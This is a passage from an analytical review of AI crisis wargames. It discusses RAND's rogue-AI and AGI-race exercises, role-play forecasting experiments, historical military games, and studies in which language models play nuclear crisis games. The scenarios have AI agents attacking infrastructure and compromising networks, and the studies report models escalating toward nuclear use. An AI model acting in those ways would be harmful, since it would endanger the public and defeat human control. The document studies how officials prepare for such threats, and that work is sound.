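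Players also said they would act more aggressively if they were uncertain about further attacks, and the same calculation shows why. If the danger of another attack lowers the value of the limited steps from 2 points to −1, those steps are the best choice only when *p* is between 55% and about 63%. A committee that fears another attack therefore has much less room to wait for evidence. Several players in every run wanted the government to invest in ways to trace AI-enabled attacks quickly, which would be very valuable in this example.

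Once players learned in the second turn that AI agents were responsible for the crisis, all four groups considered international cooperation vital, including with China. Players suggested opening a back channel to Beijing before any crisis, so that both governments would already understand the danger. They still did not trust China, and wanted ways to deter it and other states from taking advantage of the chaos.

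Smith and colleagues do not report how many players suspected China at first, or what each group finally advised the President. Their report therefore supports the claim that these players' approach to China depended on who the culprit was, but it gives little evidence of how often officials would blame the wrong one. The exercise probably made an AI easier to suspect than it would be in reality. In the first turn, the government was already considering shutdowns to contain AI agents, and people who accept an invitation to an exercise about AGI have a fair idea of what to expect.

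### What the players asked for

The report lists seven key issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks, and usually gives the number of runs in which players raised a point. These counts are easier to interpret than phrases such as "quite a few games".

| Point the players raised | Runs |
|---|---|
| Who launched the attack, and whether China was involved | All four |
| Whether more attacks were coming | All four |
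| How to shut down some vulnerable machines without shutting down all of them | All four |
| How to counterattack the rogue AI | All four |
| Backups for systems such as finance, food and health care | All four |
| How the public would respond | Two |
| Risks to security and civil rights from built-in shutdown switches | Two |
| The AI had probably compromised the networks needed to coordinate a response | One |

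Smith and colleagues do not say in which runs players raised the less common points. The officials in the fourth run must have discussed any point that came up in all four, but points from only one or two runs may have come entirely from analysts.

Every group recommended a response that required coordination with companies, other governments and civil society, but according to the detailed findings, players in only one run pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the communications they needed (last row of the table). (According to the report's less precise summary, many participants wanted secure communications.) Schelling thought other people could fill this kind of gap. The gap also suggests that the list is incomplete, because four runs could easily have missed other equally important ideas.

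Some of the most useful details are about what players did not know. They wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure but had no list of it, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which was too general for deciding what to unplug. They also doubted that the government could shut down particular kinds of machines, many of which might be foreign-made. Their ideas for attacking the AI ranged from isolating a single data centre to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area.

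In the two runs where players discussed public messaging, they disagreed about what to tell people. Some thought civilians should help, perhaps by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others replied that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. The players reached both positions themselves while trying to agree on advice, though the writer of a scenario could have given the same argument to two characters.

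Some of the players' requests came from the scenario. Its first turn already described a government considering military options and the shutdown of digital systems, so it is unsurprising that every group discussed shutdowns. The research team also chose to emphasise loss of control over AI, although it was unsure what form that would take. The team's donors included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long funded work on risks from AI. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings, and the funding matters more for the choice of crisis than for what the players said about it.

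### A Chinese moonshot

RAND has also used the method to study open rivalry with China. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, reported on six runs of an exercise that begins with intelligence about a $200 billion Chinese programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has passed a performance threshold it considers AGI and asks for government support.

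The players could not check either claim, and their advice depended on what they believed about the technology. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even one that would bypass the government's usual procedures. They more seriously considered measures that would speed up American AI at the risk of making a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who were more worried about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

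Everyone received the same briefing, so the briefing cannot explain the split. The committee in *AI 2027* divides in much the same way, but the disagreement in RAND's exercises was between real people. Their beliefs about AGI may not have caused their advice, since someone who already wanted to outpace China could easily find reasons to believe in a lasting advantage. RAND could test this by telling half of the groups that intelligence agencies expect any advantage to last only a few months. If those groups were as keen to race as the others, belief in a lasting advantage probably did not drive their advice.

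Players also argued about what was holding AI companies back. They often recommended investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They wanted the government to be able to assess technical claims itself, as did the Robot Insurgency players, who asked for rapid analysis of AI models. The repeated request is somewhat significant because the two scenarios involve quite different crises, but in both cases the designers had withheld the technical assessment that players requested.

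Participants who recommended an understanding with China were also relying on China to agree, and nobody in the room could accept or refuse on its behalf. In Kwa's first game, by contrast, someone played the Chinese government and accepted such a deal from a weak position.

### A virus and a jobs crisis

Later reports cover more runs. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, a virus designed by AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants disagreed about whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them.

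Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. These would also help against a natural outbreak, so the recommendation makes sense even if RAND's scenario is unrealistic. By contrast, a proposal to restrict AI models would be much harder to justify if AI turned out to add little to the threat.

The largest of the four reports, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma et al., 2026), appeared in November 2026. It combines 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. One scenario was an economic crisis, and the other centred on business and civil society. Players came from government, companies and civil society groups. In nearly every game they warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly, which the report concludes could overwhelm existing safety nets. More broadly, it warns that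 the economic and social disruption could outpace every tool the government has.

Twenty-six games are enough to show that the worry is common among the people RAND invites, and the mix of professions makes it harder to dismiss as a habit of security officials. However, both scenarios assume an AI that severely disrupts the economy, so the games provide no evidence that such disruption is likely. A group's discussion also cannot establish that the safety net would fail. An economist would have to estimate how many people would claim benefits, how quickly, and how long the money would last. The AI Futures Project reached a similar doubt about retraining programmes by writing a story, but the games also show that people from several professions share the doubt.

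The 26 games also took place over more than a year, while AI was changing rapidly. Each new exercise started from the state of the world at the time, so players in the last games had seen far more capable systems than players in the first. Combining the results makes it easier to see which concerns persisted, but it can hide how views changed over that period.

RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) combines five tabletop exercises with published research and interviews to study how businesses and civil society could reduce AI risks that governments are too slow to manage. Players in an exercise may not know whether a capability they want already exists, but researchers can ask practitioners in interviews.

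### Cabinets in Germany, the Netherlands and France

The European exercises come closest to the series' aim, because all of their players were senior officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 officials playing cabinet members in each. The three sessions had 45 to 60 officials in total, compared with 17 current or former government personnel in four runs of Robot Insurgency. RAND Europe developed the exercises with Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

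The crisis concerns FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer the government has funded and publicly supported. Criminals use the model for large-scale cyberattacks. To act against the developer, which they consider a national asset, ministers have to admit that they backed a dangerous product. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, with few safety restrictions. The government can then no longer solve the problem through any influence it has over FlowGPT's developer.

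The officials had no agreed threshold for declaring a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they faced one when they could have been responding. This is fairly good evidence for setting thresholds in advance, because observers saw the delay happen. The exercise may overstate the problem somewhat, since a facilitator had asked the officials to discuss the situation and no real bank or hospital needed their help.

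The officials also had no way to assess FlowGPT independently and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. They wanted governments to have their own technical experts, and saw public funding and government contracts as ways to get more information from companies. The designers had built this dependence into the story, and one of the partner organisations does the kind of testing that the officials said they needed. The recommendation may still be right. Looking at a government's staff, budget and legal powers would show whether it can test a powerful model without the developer's help.

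Shamir and colleagues also report that international negotiations were too slow during the crisis. Since everyone at the table belonged to the same cabinet, this finding must reflect either the officials' expectations or the way the scenario was written. The officials could, however, decide how widely to share intelligence about the attacks, and they disagreed about whether to limit it to a few trusted allies or share it more widely, even with potential adversaries.

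### What a prewritten second turn leaves out

Suppose a Robot Insurgency group blames China in the first turn and advises the President to send the fleet to the Taiwan Strait. A week later, the group learns that an AI was responsible and decides that it needs Beijing's help. In a game with opposing teams, the person playing China would now have American warships nearby and good reason to suspect a trick. In RAND's exercise, the second turn is the same whatever the group advised in the first, so the players can say they regret their advice but never have to deal with its consequences.

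The culprit is also always the same. Every group that suspects China discovers that it was wrong, and none discovers that it was too trusting, so players who look back on their first decision all learn the same lesson. RAND could avoid this by writing three versions of the second turn, in which the culprit is China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and drawing one at random after the players have given their advice. The facilitator would not need to invent anything, and RAND could see how groups reacted to both kinds of mistake.

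Some other exercises include an opponent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a crisis exercise in Washington in April 2025 in which participants played American agencies and foreign actors including China. One participant came away with much the same impression as RAND's players, that no plan or manual existed for such a crisis. People can notice the lack of plans without an opponent, but to learn whether China would join in locking down the world's networks, they need at least a person who is free to refuse.

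The players also don't have to pay for what they request, so a group can ask for backup systems, shutdown switches, a team of AI analysts and secure communications in the same two hours. Asking each group to divide a fixed budget among its requests would show which ones it considered urgent. This would take only a few minutes, and RAND could compare the answers across runs.

A fixed crisis lets analysts compare what the groups say, because all of them face the same second turn. If the second turn depended on which of three responses a group had chosen, four runs would be spread over three crises, with only one or two runs of each. RAND gives up the chance to see where decisions lead in exchange for comparable discussions, which suit a study of preparedness reasonably well.

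Smith and colleagues plan to use this advantage in future runs. They may give players the ability to trace the attack quickly, or infrastructure that the government has already protected, and see whether it helps. They may also ask players to criticise a finished playbook. These runs would test the requests instead of collecting more. If groups that can trace the attack quickly still argue for an hour about China, they need more than faster tracing. The comparison would require RAND to record each group's final recommendations, which its report on the first four runs does not include.

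### Exercises inside AI companies

AI companies also rehearse crises, but the public knows very little about how. In a Futurism article of 9 October, *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, Wilkins (2026) described "Pentagon-style" war games at leading companies. The article was based on an Axios report published the same morning, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, in which Curi (2026) wrote that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through what would happen if an AI catastrophe turned the public and politicians against them. The executives thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access, or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed only that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and said it does not treat these as inevitable.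 Anthropic declined to comment.

OpenAI's description fits a tabletop exercise, and neither article mentions opposing teams, rules or results. Curi's original article makes a looser comparison with the Pentagon, mentioning its war games as an example of how common such planning is. According to Curi, the companies' planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because executives want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. Many industry insiders told her they expected a major incident within six to 12 months. A company preparing for one has good reason to practise its response and keep its notes private.

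## Tests of role-play and wargames against real decisions

Nobody can yet check a game about AGI against the event it depicts. But researchers have compared role-plays of other conflicts with the real parties' decisions, and some official wargames are old enough to compare with later history. The role-play experiments are stronger evidence than the historical wargames because the researchers counted wrong forecasts as well as right ones.

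### Acting out a conflict and thinking it through

Most of the experimental evidence comes from the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong. They described real conflicts, either obscure or disguised, up to the moment of decision and asked people to choose the outcome from a list. They could then check each forecast against what the parties had done.

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared three methods on six conflicts:

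- 290 people, many of them students, read about a conflict and used their own judgment, which produced 207 forecasts.
- 21 experts in game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, made 99 forecasts.
- 933 people, mostly students, acted out the conflicts in groups. Each group's decision counted as one forecast, which gave 158.

One of the conflicts was a nurses' strike over pay. Each group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. Players received only their own role description, and adopted the role before reading about the dispute. They could hold formal meetings or talk privately in the lobby. If they had not agreed after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help, a rule that imitated a new employment law. In 18 of the 22 groups, the outcome matched the real settlement.

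Across the six conflicts, the groups were right 64% of the time, the game theorists 37%, and the people using their own judgment 28%. Random guessing would have been right 27% of the time.

A follow-up study, *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005), added three conflicts and dropped one. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the resulting eight conflicts.

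| Conflict | Random guessing | Students' own judgment | Game theorists | Groups acting it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players seek a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| A manufacturer wants to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telephone company attempts a hostile takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
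| Managers argue over investing in new steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee disputes the grading of her job | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria near war over river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Acting out the conflict gave the best forecasts in all eight conflicts. If it were no better than asking game theorists, its chance of beating them in all eight would be 0.5⁸, or one in 256. The number of conflicts matters more than the number of groups, because 22 groups acting out the same strike mostly provide information about that strike.

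Repeating the role-play with different groups also improved accuracy. A single group was right 62% of the time, but the most common decision among all the groups was right in seven of the eight conflicts. The game theorists' most common answer was right in only three. Each conflict had between 10 and 22 groups, so an AI game would probably need at least ten runs from the same starting position, with published outcomes, to get the same benefit.

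A role-play needed about six people per forecast, but the extra people do not explain its advantage. In three of the eight conflicts, students using their own judgment chose the right answer less often than random guessing would have, so a vote among them would also have chosen a wrong answer.

These comparisons don't test imagining the situation from each party's position, which a careful scenario author does all the time. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role thinking*, tested this by asking people to think about how each party would see a conflict before predicting its decision. Across nine conflicts, 103 second-year students made 107 forecasts and were right 33% of the time. Another 27 participants, postgraduates at a naval school whom the researchers classed as experts, made 101 forecasts and were right 31% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 28% of the time. Groups of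 novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

This is probably the closest published test of the difference between a written scenario and a game. Someone who writes both OpenBrain's decision and Beijing's reply is thinking about the roles, while players in a game act them out.

Expertise and extra time have helped only slightly, if at all, in tests of forecasting conflicts. This matters for *AI 2027*, which probably drew on far more knowledge and time than these students had. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) reports 106 forecasts of eight conflicts by specialists in fields such as industrial relations and conflict management. The forecasts were right 32% of the time, compared with 29% for novices. Specialists with at least five years' experience were right 29% of the time, and those with less experience 36%.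 In the 2002 study, game theorists who spent over 40 minutes on a forecast were right 40% of the time, compared with 36% for those who spent up to 25 minutes. But nobody has tested a year of drafting with a hundred reviewers, which could help more than an extra quarter of an hour.

### Why acting might help

People who take a side in a dispute read the evidence differently. Green describes an earlier experiment in which participants received identical material about a legal case. Half learned beforehand that they would represent the complainant, and half that they would represent the defendant. Each group's estimates of a fair judgment favoured its own client.

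This biases someone trying to estimate a fair judgment, but it may improve a role-play's forecast, because the real parties have the same bias. The players representing the nurses come to believe in the nurses' case, discover that the managers are just as sure of theirs, and have to resolve the dispute. A single person thinking about both sides sees the whole dispute calmly, which neither of the real parties did.

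The players' reactions also build on one another. A manager's careless remark can anger the union, whose reply makes the manager less willing to compromise. Green and Armstrong suggest that conflicts involve too many of these exchanges for one person to think through realistically. This would help explain why expertise helped so little, since knowing a lot about pay disputes does not make it easier to work out how five people will respond to one another in an argument.

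Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and police educators how accurate each method would be. The respondents expected game theorists to do better than students acting out the conflict, with median guesses of 50% and 40%.

### Objections to the experiments

The conflict that Green dropped from the later comparison was the only one in which role-playing had been less accurate than the game theorists. In it, a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products. The game theorists were right 84% of the time, and the role-playing groups 76%. In *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), Armstrong argued for leaving this case out because the players were all members of the same board and nobody represented the consumers. Without it, the groups' average accuracy in the first study falls from 64% to 61%, and the game theorists' from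 37% to 28%.

Armstrong's reason for excluding the method's one defeat fits the theory that interaction between opponents improves the forecast, but the exclusion is convenient because it was made after seeing the results. The case is also relevant to RAND's Day After exercises, in which everyone sits on the same committee. Even without an opponent, the groups in Armstrong's excluded case did much better than people using their own judgment, who were right 34% of the time. Playing a committee may therefore be worthwhile, although one conflict is little evidence.

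Ido Erev and three colleagues, and separately Paul Goodwin, questioned the choice of conflicts, suggesting that some types might suit game theorists better than others. Green replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that none of his commentators' concerns threatened his conclusion. He then chose the takeover, the job dispute and the water dispute to match the types of conflict that game theorists had tried to forecast. The game theorists did better on these, averaging 39%, but the role-playing groups averaged 63%. Green still considered eight conflicts a small sample, and admitted that he might have favoured a particular kind by choosing ones that were easy to find information about.

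The experiments also did not test game theory at its best. Only 21 of the 558 experts whom Green first contacted returned forecasts, and there is no evidence that any of them built a formal model. This limitation matters less when comparing games with written scenarios, because scenario writers rarely build formal models either.

The fixed lists of outcomes are a more serious problem. Participants knew the three to six possible decisions and had to match their group's decision to one of them. For all but two of the eight conflicts, the researchers compiled the list after the conflict had ended, so the right answer was on it even if nobody would have thought of it beforehand. The experiments therefore show that role-playing helps people choose between known possibilities, but not that it helps them discover new ones, which was Schelling's argument for games.

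A list of options can also make an outcome look simpler than it was. Green asked five people to rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, from 0 to 10. In three conflicts, including the nurses' strike, no option had a median rating of 10, so most raters thought each option failed to fully describe what had happened. On this scale, the role-players' forecasts averaged 6.6, the game theorists' 4.3 and random choices 4.1. Role-play still came first, but its lead over random choice was smaller than the gap between 62% and 28%.

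The briefings had a similar advantage because they were written after the conflicts were over, when it is hard to leave out the facts that turned out to matter. Everyone received the same description, so this does not explain why one method beat another, but it probably made all the scores higher than they would be for a conflict still in progress.

Nearly all of these results come from Green and Armstrong, who reused many of the same conflicts across their papers. In 2005 Green could find no comparison of this kind by other researchers, and no independent group appears to have repeated the main comparison with new conflicts since. A result this surprising needs an independent test, though the difference between 60% and 33% is large enough that some of it would probably remain.

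### The SIGMA games on Vietnam

Between 1962 and 1967, the Pentagon's Joint Staff ran ten games, known as SIGMA, on the conflict in Southeast Asia. The Hoover Institution's archive describes the first of the two 1964 games, held from 6 to 9 April with three teams of about 15 players. One team played the United States and South Vietnam, another North Vietnam and the Viet Cong (the communist guerrillas in the South), and the third China. The teams wrote out their moves, and a control group of experts decided what happened next. Players in the series included McGeorge Bundy, the President's national security adviser, and Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force.

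The second game, in September 1964, tested the idea that bombing would persuade North Vietnam to stop supporting the war in the South. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) reported the account of Robert Johnson, the State Department official who led the wider study that included the game. A team under General Earle Wheeler played North Vietnam and responded to the bombing by sending more troops south. When the game ended, the Americans were still bombing and South Vietnam was worse off than ever.

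The real bombing campaign began in March 1965. According to the National Security Archive's *Trial by Force*, estimates of communist strength rose from 160,000 to about 260,000 in the next phase of the war, while American forces grew from 40,000 to 201,000. The games also anticipated the eventual deployment of more than half a million American troops and large protests at home. In one game, marines landed at Da Nang on 26 February 1965, ten days before the real landing. The close match is less remarkable because some of the players were helping to plan the war. Hanoi's actual response is a better test of the games because none of the players controlled it.

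However, analysts had reached much the same conclusion without a game. Johnson's committee had doubted from the start that bombing would work. US intelligence agencies had also judged that it would not make Hanoi stop supporting the guerrillas, the New York Times reported from the Pentagon Papers. RAND researchers who had interviewed about 145 defectors and captured fighters found the Viet Cong highly motivated. In the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), a panel discussion about the games, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider pointed out that several officials connected with this research had played the communist side. The game may have reproduced what those players already believed.

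Some players took the result seriously. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, write that CIA director John McCone and George Ball, the second most senior official at the State Department, lost confidence in bombing partly because of the games. Ball asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why they were considering air attacks when a recent wargame had shown that such attacks would not work. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, in October 1964 Ball also sent Rusk, Bundy and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara a long memorandum comparing an air offensive with other options, including a political settlement.

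But Bundy, LeMay and McNamara rejected the games as biased or useless. Robert Johnson thought that President Lyndon Johnson had probably read the results, but Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that they got past McNamara. Either way, policymakers felt that they had no acceptable alternative, because they expected a negotiated settlement to lead quickly to a communist takeover. The 1965 game ran from 26 July to 5 August, too late to affect the decision on the large troop increase, which the President announced on 28 July. The organisers had planned a briefing of several hours for senior officials, but the officials gave it 30 minutes.

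### Millennium Challenge and Crimson Contagion

Millennium Challenge 2002 was the most expensive wargame in American military history, at $250 million. For three weeks in July and August 2002, the US armed forces tested new ideas about fast, networked warfare in a scenario set in 2007, against an invented Persian Gulf state. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans could not intercept them, then struck first with missiles and small boats. In the simulation, the Americans lost 16 warships.

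The organisers refloated the fleet and restricted what Van Riper could do. He gave up his command during the exercise and complained that it had become scripted. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the restart, saying that ending on the first day would have wasted the remaining time. This was a fair point, since thousands of real troops were waiting to practise. But the command in charge was wrong to treat the rest of the exercise as support for the new ideas after stopping the opponent from exploiting their weaknesses.

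No war like the one in the exercise took place in 2007, so there is no real outcome to compare with the exercise. Van Riper's attack drew attention to the threat from small boats, and newspapers recalled it when Iranian speedboats approached American warships in January 2008. In Bartels's terms the exercise was a successful innovation game, although its estimate of how well the attack would work at sea depended on the computer model.

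Crimson Contagion was a series of exercises that the US health department ran from January to August 2019 with other federal agencies, 12 states and many hospitals. In its scenario, travellers brought a new strain of influenza from China to the United States, where it made 110 million people ill and killed 586,000. Participants did not know which agency was in charge. States had trouble obtaining equipment, and the country could not make enough masks and other supplies. A draft report recorded these problems in October 2019.

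Covid-19 reached the United States about three months later, and the same problems appeared. States competed for masks and ventilators, and in March 2020 the government moved leadership of the response from the health department to its disaster agency. The organisers had chosen the pandemic and its origin, so the resemblance to Covid-19 reflects their judgment and luck. Officials could have found the mask shortage without an exercise, by counting their stock. The confusion over who was in charge is better evidence of the exercise's value, because it arose when participants had to use the real plans.

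Even a government that took the report seriously could not have rebuilt a stockpile or a domestic industry in three months. The problem was not new either, since the country had not fully replaced the masks it used in the 2009 influenza pandemic.

### The games people remember

These cases are famous partly because later events made them look wise. No smallpox epidemic has followed Dark Winter, the 2001 smallpox game, but people don't remember it or dozens of other exercises as failures. Even within the SIGMA series, people mostly recall the 1964 games. One of the 1966 games assumed that famine and military losses had made North Vietnam ready to wind down the war, which did not happen.

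Remembering successes more often than failures can make wargames seem much more accurate than they are. Suppose that 20% of wargames are right about the event they concern, and that people remember 90% of the successes but only 5% of the failures. Out of 100 games, they will remember 18 successes and 4 failures. About 82% of the games they remember will have been right, compared with 20% of all the games.

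Later accounts can also overstate what a game showed. Knowledge at Wharton's *Role Playing as a Forecasting Tool* cites the Vietnam games as a success for role-playing, and states that they showed that not bombing was better than either limited or full-scale bombing. But the historian Mark Moyar told the Hoover panel that the SIGMA games had mostly examined gradually increasing pressure. He thought they would have been more useful if they had also tried much heavier bombing or an invasion of the North. Moyar believes that heavy bombing in 1972 finally brought Hanoi to an agreement. Other historians would dispute that, but the 1964 games cannot settle the question if their players hardly tried heavy bombing.

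The US Navy's wargames of a war with Japan are another well-known success with a similar weakness. Admiral Chester Nimitz remarked that they had been so thorough that only the kamikaze attacks surprised him. If officers play a war in enough different ways, one version will resemble what happens. That is excellent preparation, but it does not mean that anyone could have picked out the right version in advance.

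Schneider made the same point about SIGMA. The control group guessed correctly about the Viet Cong's endurance and about public opinion, but she thought a hundred more runs might have produced very different outcomes.

Stories about ignored games need similar care. Green describes how executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, role-played their competitors in a newly divided market. They disregarded the role-play because the behaviour in it was so unlike what they expected. A manager later told Green that the role-play had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost". It may have been right, but companies also disregard role-plays that turn out to be wrong, and their managers have no reason to tell a researcher about those.

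The remedy is to choose the games before looking at how they turned out. The Hoover Institution planned to publish about 1,300 wargaming documents, which should make it easier to take every game from a given period and count the failures. Organisers of new games could write down in advance what their results imply about the world, and by what date.

### Nuclear restraint in the records

Reid Pauly, a political scientist, came closer to this in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018). He examined the declassified records of 26 political-military wargames played by American officials and other people experienced in diplomacy and defence. He used the players' decisions to assess five common explanations for why no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945: fear of retaliation, lack of military usefulness, reluctance to set a precedent, concern for reputation, and ethics.

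The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against countries that had none, so fear of nuclear retaliation by the enemy cannot fully explain their reluctance. This pattern across 26 games supports Schelling's recollection of his own games and is stronger evidence than his recollection alone. The records also include some of the players' reasons and provide a human baseline for the language models that now play similar crisis games.

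The games match the historical record, in which no government has used nuclear weapons since 1945. This is only a modest test, because a prediction of "no nuclear use" in every crisis after 1945 would have been right each time. Players might also be cautious because colleagues are watching, whereas a real president would be under pressures that no game can reproduce. The players were American, so the records are much weaker evidence of how a Soviet leader would have behaved.

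The result still depends on the kind of game. In the few runs of Intelligence Rising where players used nuclear weapons, the players were different from those in Pauly's games, the game was about to end, and a rival's success could mean total defeat. Pauly's records cannot show which of these differences mattered. Experienced officials could play that final turn several times, with and without an announcement that the game would continue. If they attacked only when the game was ending, the attacks would look more like a product of the rules than evidence of a danger from AI.

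### From familiar conflicts to AGI

In *Role Playing*, Armstrong (2001) recommends that a role-play match the real situation in key respects, and that players be somewhat similar to the people they represent. The experiments suggest players need not be very similar. Ten groups of students played out the dispute between Iraq and Syria, both military dictatorships at the time, and nine reached the real outcome. In one session on the steel investment, Green gave the chairman's role to students who considered themselves natural leaders and the financial roles to those good with numbers. Five of the eight groups in that session were right, compared with five of the nine groups to which he had assigned roles at random.

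This is mildly encouraging for games in which AI researchers play presidents and party leaders, but it doesn't help with the role of a misaligned AI.

Matching the situation is even harder. To describe the job dispute, Green interviewed the three people most involved and asked them to comment on his drafts. The designer of a game about AGI has nobody to interview and has to guess how fast the technology moves, what inspectors can detect and how large a lead is decisive. Suppose groups are right 62% of the time when the briefing is accurate, but only 31% of the time, the same rate as students using their own judgment, when it is wrong about something important. If the briefing has a 30% chance of being accurate, the groups will be right about 40% of the time (0.3 × 0.62 + 0.7 × 0.31), and their advantage over unaided judgment will shrink from 31 percentage points to about 9.

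Most AI games also ask players for a long series of decisions, while Green and Armstrong tested only one decision at a time. If each decision in a game has a 62% chance of matching reality, given that the earlier ones did, five in a row will match about 9% of the time. Someone who thinks about the roles instead, with a 33% chance each time, will match all five about 0.4% of the time. At those rates, neither method reliably predicts how a long scenario ends, although the game does much better.

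The results are most likely to carry over to the parts of an AI crisis that resemble older conflicts. A company resisting nationalisation, employees threatening to strike, and two governments bargaining over inspections are disputes between a few people with a lot at stake, like those in the experiments. A game about such a dispute could start from a stated assumption, such as a two-month lead, and have players decide only what the parties would do next. The outcome would depend on that assumption, but readers could see what it was. The experiments give no reason to trust a game on whether retraining a model works or how quickly the model improves, because these are not decisions people make.

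Researchers could test part of this now. Green wanted more studies of unresolved conflicts, because nobody can write the briefing or the list of outcomes for them with hindsight. Disputes about AI, such as those over the release of a model or the export of chips, are common enough for such studies. Several groups could act out each dispute while experienced scenario writers recorded what they expected, and the organisers could seal both sets of forecasts until the real parties decided. If the groups are right 60% of the time and the writers 33%, as in the 2011 study, the groups would have the better score in about 95% of tests with 20 independent disputes. A tie or a win for the writers would be a good reason to doubt that the advantage of acting extends to AI.

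## Language models as players and facilitators

Many of the tests suggested so far would need more runs than organisers can arrange with human players. Some researchers have therefore given the roles to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model can play the same crisis hundreds of times without remembering the previous run. Researchers can change one sentence of a briefing and keep everything else the same. The computer also stores every word, so nobody has to reconstruct a game from memory. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, also argues that human wargames are costly and opaque, and that AI tools would bring more people into foreign policy debates.

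These advantages matter little if models behave too differently from the people they replace, and most of the research has examined whether they do.

### How a simulation runs

A typical simulation has four steps, and the last three repeat every turn:

1. A researcher writes a role prompt that tells each model which government or company it represents, what resources it has and sometimes what it wants.
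2. The program sends each model the current situation, and the model writes private reasoning that its rivals never see.
3. Each model chooses a move, either from a list or in its own words.
4. An adjudicator works out the results, which go into the next turn's prompts. The adjudicator can be a fixed rule in the program or another language model that narrates what happens.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models reason privately in stages as they played a nuclear crisis game. Each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. As in Intelligence Rising, each side committed to its choice before seeing the other's. Over 329 turns the models wrote about 780,000 words, roughly three times the length of the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's advisers during the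 Cuban missile crisis.

No human game has left such a full record of its players' reasons. But a model can write a reason that had little to do with its choice, and Payne separated the stages partly to see whether the stated reasons affect its decisions or only appear alongside them.

### The first escalation studies

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models as players. In each simulation, copies of one model played eight fictional nations, choosing from actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes, and another model summarised the consequences. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Arms races were common, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. The study had no human players, so it could not show whether people given the same options would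 have done the same.

In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024), teams drawn from 107 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models simulated the teams' responses. The models' responses broadly matched the teams', but the models could be more aggressive and were sensitive to changes in the scenario. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its responses. When a model simulated a team's discussion, the simulated players disagreed far too little. This is a serious fault in a substitute for exercises like RAND's, which are useful largely because they record what advisers disagree about.

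Companies have since replaced the models in both studies with much more capable ones. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both, still sees a tendency to escalate in models. She and McSpadden discussed why models tend to escalate once the stakes become open-ended in a September 2026 podcast, *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen*.

### Nuclear crises with and without a goal

Payne's players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. In 95% of them, both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert. Counting each side of each game separately, Claude reached or exceeded the level of tactical nuclear use 86% of the time, Gemini 79% and GPT-5.2 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. The mildest choice any of them made was to return to the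 starting position, which they did in about 7% of moves.

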